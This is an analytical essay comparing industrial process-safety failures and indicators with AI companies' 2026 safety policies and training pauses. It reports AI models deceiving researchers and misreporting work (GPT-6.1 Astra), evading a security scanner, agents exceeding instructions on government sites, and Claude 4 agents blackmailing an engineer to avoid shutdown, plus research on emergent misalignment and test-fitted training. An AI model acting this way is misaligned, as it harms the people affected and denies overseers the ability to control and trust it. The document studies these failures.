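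*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. It also warned that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled an earlier explanation of such policies, under which a company would delay development "if needed" to get its safeguards ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless others carry on". Another reader pointed out that the explanation had also discussed escape clauses. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy already said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The February revision is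 therefore a real change but a smaller one than it first appears, because it moved an existing exception from a footnote to the centre of the policy.

On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later it replaced the policy, saying it wanted to restructure the rules before reaching the higher levels. The timing is consistent with either prudence or a wish to avoid its own limit.

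### Reviewing a change before making it

Chemical plants have a procedure for this problem, called management of change. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard, staff must review most changes to equipment and procedures before making them, and record the technical basis for each change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorize it. A supervisor may still be able to raise a tank's alarm level, but has to justify the change before the tank fills. The National Commission found that none of the nine risky decisions at Macondo had gone through this kind of formal review.

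This procedure helps distinguish a justified revision from normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a rule first and change it later or never. Anthropic's 2024 switch to less frequent testing fits this pattern slightly, because its staff had already missed the deadline. The February 2026 revision looks like a deliberate decision rather than drift, because Anthropic changed the rule before it believed any model had crossed the relevant threshold. It also published its reasons and a log of changes, and its policy requires the board to approve revisions.

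A deliberate decision to accept more risk can still be a bad one. Anthropic explained at length why it couldn't keep the old commitment, but it didn't say how much risk the new one would add. Reviewers at a plant would have had to consider that. Anthropic also set no end date for the change. Its policy lets it publish a revision on the day the revision takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

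Most companies make it even harder to judge whether a revised safety commitment is an adaptation or a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't tell the difference because change logs were missing. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they were willing to accept, and if a company has never stated that level, nobody can measure how far a revision has moved it.

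Another Anthropic revision, from July 2026, concerned the threshold for automated AI research and is harder to classify. Under Anthropic's definition, a company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. A doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold increase in a normal year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

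On July 8, Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. METR later judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after the rewording, on July 15, were already past the threshold. Loosening a threshold when models may already have been past it invites hard questions, but Anthropic had a technical reason. The threshold is supposed to detect runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the change.

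### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for its revision was that a lone pause lets careless rivals set the pace. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a disaster can come only from whichever company first builds a certain very powerful model, and a careful company is ahead of a careless rival. The chance of disaster is

(1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *r*

where *q* is the chance that the rival finishes first, *c* is the risk from the careful company's model, and *r* is the risk from the rival's. Take invented values of 20% for *q*, 10% for *c* and 20% for *r*. The total risk is then 12%.

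Now suppose the careful company pauses for safety work. The work cuts its own risk to 4%, but the pause gives the rival time to catch up. The pause lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 50%. If that chance rises to 40%, the total risk falls to 10.4%, but if it rises to 60%, the total risk climbs to 13.6%.

Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it holds only if the pause is long enough, or the race close enough, to change who is likely to win. A two-week pause by a company with a three-month lead would barely affect *q*. The same pause could matter more between OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep overtaking each other.

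The argument also holds only if the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's model carries a 10% risk, the same as the careful company's before its pause, then pausing can't raise the total risk, whoever wins. Every company probably thinks it is more careful than its rivals, so some of them must be mistaken.

The model also treats the rival's risk as fixed. If the careful company published what it learned during the pause, and the rival used it to cut its risk from 20% to 10%, the total would fall to 7.6% even if the rival had a 60% chance of finishing first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this might happen. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing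 his own company's influence, so he may overestimate it, but competition for staff is a plausible way for safety practices to spread.

The weakest assumption is that only the first model matters. The Hugging Face attack came from a test of models that were not the first of their kind. When harms like that add up across companies, a company that pauses removes its own share of the risk, and total risk rises only if rivals speed up enough to outweigh that reduction.

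In an older model, companies choose how much safety to give up for speed. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about how far each has got. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every launch, so each has a fairly good idea of how close the others are.

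### The calls for a slower pace

If all the leading companies slow down together, *q* stays roughly the same while the risks from each model fall. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would delay its plan to sell shares to the public.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, he added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful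 AI first. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Making these calls required little sacrifice. A law that slowed every company would also hurt Anthropic's business less than pausing alone, so its chief executive had a commercial reason to prefer one. But the race model also supports such a law, and the proposal may still be right even though it suits the company. OpenAI's decision on its share sale is somewhat better evidence because the company gave up money or delayed receiving it, though it may have had other reasons to wait.

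The American government showed little interest in forcing the pace down. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less anything changes, and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

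### OpenAI's pauses

Some companies had meanwhile stopped work without waiting for a law. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one incident, the model had evaded a security scanner by reassembling a password-like credential only while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

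The first pause in training came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them, and extended monitoring to more of the company's work. The largest planned training run was still on hold when the two weeks ended.

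OpenAI didn't give the dates of the two weeks, though Condon places the halt in July. OpenAI said it had separately stopped running its frontier models on research computers immediately after the attack, wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could restart, and gave priority to safety research.

OpenAI reported that stopping came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. A company that only wanted good publicity could have gotten it for less money. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much later its models arrived without knowing the original schedule.

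OpenAI also slowed Astra's release on August 7. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The model went on sale in September as GPT-6 Astra, so the delay lasted weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on September 25. According to Condon, this was hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, agents found keys to government data but collected only public information. Agents also took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

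OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restart, as NASA's old launch rule had done, but "confident" is a much looser standard than a test result. The incidents had happened over the summer, but OpenAI paused training on the day it made them public. Publicity may therefore have influenced the decision as much as the danger did, unless OpenAI had only just worked out what its agents had done.

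### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

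*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Failing both is worse than failing either one, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it, but may never find out about one that oversteps and hides it. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

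Reports differed on what OpenAI had decided. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) implied that the model might still come out, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) implied that it wouldn't. The difference matters for momentum pressure because if OpenAI scrapped the model, it gave up work it had already paid for. If it delayed the model, staff had to keep improving it until it passed, and might have tuned it to the tests it had failed.

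OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The version number doesn't show whether it is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a different model, and the September reports can't show how much better it did on the two evaluations before its release. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted at the time that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it was measuring (Science Media Centre). He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem, so the company would need evidence that the improvement held elsewhere. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard that was applied to GPT-6.1 or a lower one.

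Still, this is the best example so far of an AI company holding back a finished product because of a test. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The decision was easier for OpenAI than it might have been a month earlier, because it had just given customers GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models.

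### Anthropic's delays and its research threshold

Anthropic was at first less inclined to stop. In a 186-page report published in mid-August, it concluded that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped roles as both prepared to sell shares. By September 2, Anthropic had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training amid concern about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

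In this case, Anthropic paused soon after OpenAI did. That is only slight evidence against the assumption that rivals carry on when one company pauses. Both companies had found their agents hacking other people's systems, so Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI hadn't.

In November, Anthropic reached a safety threshold of its own. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its share sale. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

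A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The filing probably deserves more weight than a blog post would, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But that liability also gives a company a reason to disclose any risk it can think of.

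METR had examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Well-specified tasks are only part of what a model can do, so the estimate doesn't show that overall progress was twice as fast.

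In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and it found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. If METR was right, Anthropic was up to four months late in recognizing that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't use it to decide who was right.

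Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's policy requires the company to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work, publish its findings, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. The policy requires a delay in only two situations, and whether either applies depends on Anthropic's own view of competitors whose internal work it can't see.

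Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause went further than meeting the threshold required by itself. But the threshold concerns AI speeding up research inside the company, and pausing releases doesn't slow that down. It could even speed up that research if computing power that would have served customers goes to research.

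### Do the stops show that pressure lost?

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped or slowed | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | The model evaded security controls |
| July–August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber results |
| August 7 | OpenAI: Astra's release | Astra's cyber results |
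| By September 2 | Anthropic: some advanced training | Attacks by rogue agents |
| September 25 | OpenAI: training of its latest models | Agents exceeded their instructions on government websites |
| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two safety tests |
| By November 30 | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | The research threshold |

These cases show that production pressure doesn't always keep AI companies from stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time and probably revenue, and unlike the manager on Claymore, their leaders used their authority to halt work. Pressure may instead raise the amount of evidence a company needs before it stops. The table fits that claim fairly well, since four of the seven stops followed something a model had actually done. The responders' advice on June 27 to let OpenAI's test continue also fits.

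The other three stops are harder to explain this way, because they followed test results or a forecast. But they also came after the attack, when the companies had less to lose by stopping. Customers, investigators and politicians were all asking about safety, and each company could see that its main rival was slowing down too. According to Woods, a safety department's influence fades with the memory of an accident, so stops made within five months of one can't show whether the change will last.

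The list is also selective. Companies announce when they stop, but cases where someone asked for a stop and didn't get one usually come out through leaks or lawsuits. Seven stops in eight cases would suggest that companies usually choose safety, and seven in a hundred would suggest the opposite, but nobody outside the companies knows the total.

Better evidence would come from a company that withheld a valuable model long after the last accident, while a competitor was launching its own. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI was selling a new model at the time and the attack had happened only two months earlier. Anthropic's pause may become a stronger test if it continues into 2027, because its rivals can release new models in the meantime.

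## Why low injury rates say little about the risk of disaster

The injury rates that BP's executives had before the Texas City refinery exploded in March 2005 mostly counted falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with explosions. By that measure, the company's American refineries seemed to be getting safer, with fewer workers hurt each year, and BP's rates were better than the industry average.

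### What the Baker Panel found

In August 2005, after two more serious incidents at Texas City that summer, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its eleven members included a retired admiral who had run the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a union official who monitored refinery safety, a former head of safety at DuPont, and Douglas Wiegmann, whose simulator study had examined why pilots fly on into bad weather.

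The Panel assessed safety culture, safety management and corporate oversight at BP's five American refineries: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Its charter barred it from assigning blame, and it left the causes of the explosion, including the role of cost-cutting, to the Chemical Safety Board.

Panel members toured each refinery and held a public meeting nearby. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents, while outside engineers checked equipment and records. The Panel surveyed 10,298 employees and contractors, and 7,451 replied. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers, but not with hourly workers. Because the Panel wrote its own questionnaire, it had no results from other companies to compare with BP's. It therefore had strong evidence about how BP measured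 safety, but only weak evidence about whether BP was worse than its rivals. The Panel doubted that BP was the only company to rely too heavily on injury rates.

It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave executives a "false sense of confidence". The refining business's safety and environmental report for 2005 tracked three rates of death or injury, the rate of vehicle accidents, and four environmental measures. Three months after the explosion, BP staff prepared a paper on the company's "Safety Story" that covered its record on deaths and injuries but included no past measures of process safety.

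BP had more relevant figures. Most refinery fires start with leaks, and at Texas City the number of leaks of oil, gas or other material rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. In 2003, BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks across the company. The Panel thought BP had either not understood or not accepted what such data meant.

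BP had understandable reasons to focus on personal safety. American law requires companies to record injuries, so executives could easily compare their rates with competitors'. Driving accidents also caused 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003, so it made sense to work on preventing them. The Panel criticized BP for neglecting process safety, not for caring about personal safety.

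The Baker Panel's report is less clear about who at BP knew that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of disaster. According to one passage, executives learned this only after Texas City, but according to another, BP already knew it from three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. Both could be true if BP's specialists learned the lesson but its executives didn't, which would be another example of structural secrecy.

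In a 2009 survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, 331 process safety professionals had read at least some of the Panel's report. About 77% of these readers still thought personal and process safety were positively related, and 12% thought they were unrelated. The majority may well be right, since a well-run company is likely to do better at both. But a manager can improve one without improving the other, so a positive relationship doesn't make injury rates a good measure of explosion risk.

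### Longford and the visit to the Deepwater Horizon

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, had described the same mistake five years before Texas City. In September 1998, part of Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, lost its flow of warm oil, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators restored the flow, the steel cracked and the escaping gas caught fire. Two workers died, and most of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply. Esso had won an industry award for going all of 1997 without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

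A month before the explosion, equipment at the plant had also become dangerously cold, but nobody filed an incident report. Hopkins argued that Esso had built its reporting around injuries, and this event had caused none. The focus on injuries therefore gave executives a misleading number and helped keep a near miss from the people who could have learned from it.

In *Management Walk-Arounds*, Hopkins studies the executives' visit to the Deepwater Horizon. Two managers from BP and two from Transocean arrived about seven hours before the blowout. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The managers had come partly to emphasize safety, but Hopkins points out that they gave almost no attention to the safety-critical work going on around them. He blames a habit of thinking about safety as "slips, trips and falls".

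All four visitors had once been drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins believes they would almost certainly have recognized the warning signs and stopped the work if they had concentrated on the well, but that seems too confident. The crew also had long drilling experience, but they looked at the same gauges and accepted the "bladder effect", and a visitor could easily have deferred to them. Still, the visitors had not spent the evening convincing themselves of an explanation, and someone who asked why the pressure was 1,400 psi in one pipe and zero in the other would at least have made the crew defend their answer.

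### Bonuses for fewer injuries

BP also tied pay to the injury rate. According to the Baker Panel, the Texas City manager's performance contract for 2005 set targets for recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills of more than one barrel, and greenhouse gas emissions. Only the spill target was even arguably connected to process safety. Until 2006, the only safety measure in the contract of BP's head of refining and marketing was how often injuries kept people off work. Every refinery worker also took part in a bonus scheme whose safety targets were usually injury rates.

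Such bonuses direct managers' attention towards injuries, and they can also distort the figures. If a cut hand costs the whole refinery part of its bonus, the injured worker has a reason not to report it. BP's own investigators found no direct evidence that people at Texas City were deliberately hiding incidents, but they warned that the rewards could discourage reporting. Some refineries also paid a bonus for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, which is a very direct form of production pressure. The Panel thought this might well encourage workers to take risks with process safety.

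After the explosion, BP's refineries began to reward "Great Days", which most refineries defined as days without a recordable injury, an environmental incident or an effect on the neighbours. The Panel thought this still mainly measured personal safety. It preferred another new target, which rewarded staff for completing the process safety repairs and changes that auditors had requested.

Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. By the company's own measures, which included the injury rate across its whole fleet, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. The company had probably calculated these measures correctly, because eleven deaths hardly change a rate that covers thousands of workers and counts a death the same as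 a cut that needs stitches.

### How much an injury rate can show

American companies usually report the recordable injury rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. The rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about how much a hundred full-time workers work in a year.

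A plant with 1,000 full-time workers puts in about 2 million hours a year. If ten of them have recordable injuries, the rate is 1.0. But the number of injuries in any one year is partly luck. If injuries happen independently and at a steady average rate, their yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of ten gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.8 for the plant's underlying rate.

Suppose the plant has only six injuries the next year. The manager can announce a 40% improvement, but this would be weak evidence that anything had changed. If the underlying risk was the same in both years, the sixteen injuries would still split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. If the company pays a bonus for getting the rate down to 0.8, or eight injuries, a manager who did nothing and whose underlying rate stayed at 1.0 would earn it about one year in three.

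In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analyzed the injury records of ten construction companies. They found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random. A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with more than 100 months of data. They concluded that companies using the rate to judge performance are probably rewarding chance. The researchers had themselves relied on the same rate in several earlier studies.

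They also found no association between a company's injury rate and deaths among its workers. Deaths are so rare that a weak link might not have shown up in the data, and construction workers seldom die in the kind of explosion that destroys a refinery. But falls cause both minor injuries and deaths on building sites. If injury rates don't predict deaths there, they are unlikely to predict refinery explosions, which have less in common with everyday injuries.

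A record of no disasters is just as uninformative. If years of postponed maintenance raised a plant's risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, the plant would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without one, compared with 99% if the risk hadn't risen. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the risk had risen would still put it at about 48% after ten years without a disaster. The injury rate could fall steadily over the same ten years, because the gloves and handrails that prevent injuries don't keep pipes from corroding.

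### Heinrich's triangle

Managers had a reasonable basis for thinking that minor injuries could indicate the risk of disaster. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle with the serious injury at the top. Heinrich thought that small and serious accidents mostly had the same causes, so a company that reduced the small ones would also prevent serious ones.

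The triangle mixes different kinds of accident. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, 96 from falls and cuts and four from leaks of hot or flammable liquid. A campaign for better gloves and handrails halves the number from falls and cuts. Minor injuries drop from 100 to 52, but the leaks continue as before and so does the risk of an explosion. Heinrich's ratio was an average over the accidents he studied, and it need not stay the same when a company prevents only the kinds that don't lead to disaster.

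The ratio of near misses to major incidents varied widely among BP's refineries. In the Baker Panel's figures for 2000 to 2005, Carson reported 36 near misses for every major incident, while Cherry Point reported 1,770. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how willing people were to report near misses. Cherry Point reported almost 300 a year on average and had one major incident in the whole period, and the Panel judged its culture to be very open and trusting. A manager who took a high number of near misses as a sign of danger would have worried more about Cherry Point than about Carson, which reported far fewer near misses but had six major incidents.

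Part of Heinrich's idea is still useful. The Panel treated near misses such as small releases and opened relief valves as precursors of worse events, because the same faulty equipment or bad procedure can cause both. A small leak is therefore better evidence of the risk of a large leak than a sprained ankle is. Before using a minor failure to judge the risk of a severe one, a manager needs to know whether they have a common cause, which is less obvious for AI models than for refineries.

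### Everyday and severe failures in AI

AI companies can easily measure how often a model refuses reasonable requests, how many users complain, how much of its output breaks content rules, and how well it scores on benchmarks. They also need to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon, whether attackers could get past its security, and whether the company could lose control of it.

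The everyday measures are much more precise than injury rates. If a company checks a random million conversations and finds 1,000 that break its rules, it knows the true rate to within about 6%. But a precise measure can still be irrelevant to the risk of disaster, and its precision may make it more persuasive. For example, the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in OpenAI's internal tests, so customers couldn't have complained about them.

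Averages are also misleading when the harm depends on a few unusual users. A model might refuse 99.9% of requests for help with weapons, nearly all from curious people who give up at once, and still help the one person who has found a working jailbreak. Benchmark scores can even improve as the risk of disaster increases, whereas reducing minor injuries doesn't make a refinery more likely to explode. A model that gets better at biology and programming is more useful to customers, but it may also be better at designing a pathogen or breaking into a server.

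AI companies are less likely than BP to make this mistake in its simplest form, because their frontier safety frameworks call for separate tests of severe dangers. There is no public evidence that an executive approved a release because complaints had fallen. The closest case is probably the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released partly because users in a trial liked it. But Anthropic has shown how a company can improve its score on a test for severe failures without making those failures much less likely.

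In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This training had worked well enough when people mainly chatted with the models, but it didn't carry over to agents. The case is fairly similar to BP's, in that good behaviour in a common, low-stakes setting was a poor guide to behaviour in a rare, high-stakes one.

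The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the test, all showing an assistant that resisted temptation. Averaged over three dilemmas, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this material brought it to about 1%. Someone who saw only these results would have thought the problem nearly solved, even though training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

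Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Bonuses for low injury rates have a similar effect when they discourage people from reporting injuries. Anthropic used some training that resembled the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

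Another experiment in the same paper weakens the comparison with refineries. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Claude had no tools in these conversations and faced no temptation itself. Its misbehaviour in the original test still fell to about 1%, with a twenty-eighth as much training material, and it did better on a broad audit. Improving how the model gave advice also reduced blackmail, whereas teaching refinery workers to hold the handrail doesn't repair the relief valves.

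This carry-over was not automatic. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Both studies come largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests may have missed situations where a model would do serious harm.

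### When small and severe failures share a cause

The best argument against the parallel between refineries and AI models is that all of a model's answers come from the same network, so a change that makes it slightly worse in one area could make it much worse in others. In a refinery, a loose handrail and a corroded pipe are separate objects, and different people look after them.

Researchers have seen this happen and call it emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers disagree about why. One theory is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and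 that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious one. If that is right, Heinrich's assumption could be more accurate for AI models than it was for factories, and a rise in petty misconduct would be a real warning.

Domingues and colleagues tested how closely different failures move together. They trained eight models, all with weights that anyone can download, on thirteen sets of data known to cause the problem. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using only questions outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

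shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60% of tests before the training and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40.

Most earlier studies relied on one overall rate, often based on just eight questions. This rate correlated strongly with the total amount of change (0.84), but it left about 40% of the variation in the separate behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of trained models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination had shifted by 0.18. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

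Answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons changed least. In the model that deteriorated most, the average shift across all behaviours was 0.565, but the shift for these answers was only 0.176. This suggests that a model's caution about weapons is relatively hard to damage by accident, but it also means that general misbehaviour is a poor gauge of the risk that a model will help with weapons.

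These results are not conclusive for frontier models. Domingues and colleagues deliberately trained their models on bad examples, ran each combination only once, and used models well behind the best commercial ones. One of the eight models hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design limited what the training could alter. The researchers also tested the models' answers to questions, which may be a poor guide to what agents do over several days with network access.

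The refinery lesson therefore applies well to weapons assistance and security failures, which depend mainly on the model's capabilities, the quality of the safeguards and the attackers' skill. Complaints and ordinary refusals are weak evidence about any of these. The lesson applies less well to loss of control, which depends partly on the model's tendencies. A model that lies about small tasks may be more likely to lie about large ones, so its everyday dishonesty is worth investigating. OpenAI acted on roughly this reasoning when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work.

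But even if small and severe failures often share a cause, a model can have a severe fault that never shows up in everyday use. The Claude 4 models behaved well in most chats, but some of them resorted to blackmail when they had tools and a reason to use them. Good everyday behaviour is even weaker evidence of safety when a model can detect that it is being tested.

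## Leading and lagging indicators in plants and in AI companies

Managers can't judge the risk of an explosion from injury rates, but they can measure whether the barriers against it are working. Refineries and chemical plants have had detailed published methods for doing this since 2006. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was still planning how to work with developers on practices that might later inform formal standards.

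### Indicators for a tank alarm

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked with the chemical industry to develop a method for setting process safety indicators after the incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex. Its guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), pairs a lagging indicator with one or two leading indicators for each important set of barriers.

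HSE's worked example is a site with two groups of 80 storage tanks, which staff fill mostly from ships. They first list what could go wrong, such as overfilling a tank, and what should prevent it, such as a high-level alarm. Then they agree that the alarms should give a correct warning whenever conditions exceed safe limits. The lagging indicator is the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during a test. The leading indicators are the percentages of alarm tests and alarm repairs that staff complete on schedule.

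Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers want to hear about a problem. Suppose the site has 40 alarm tests due each quarter and the tolerance is 95%. If staff complete only 36 tests, or 90%, managers have to find out why. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, rather than the person responsible for the tests, because that person could set it low enough to excuse falling behind.

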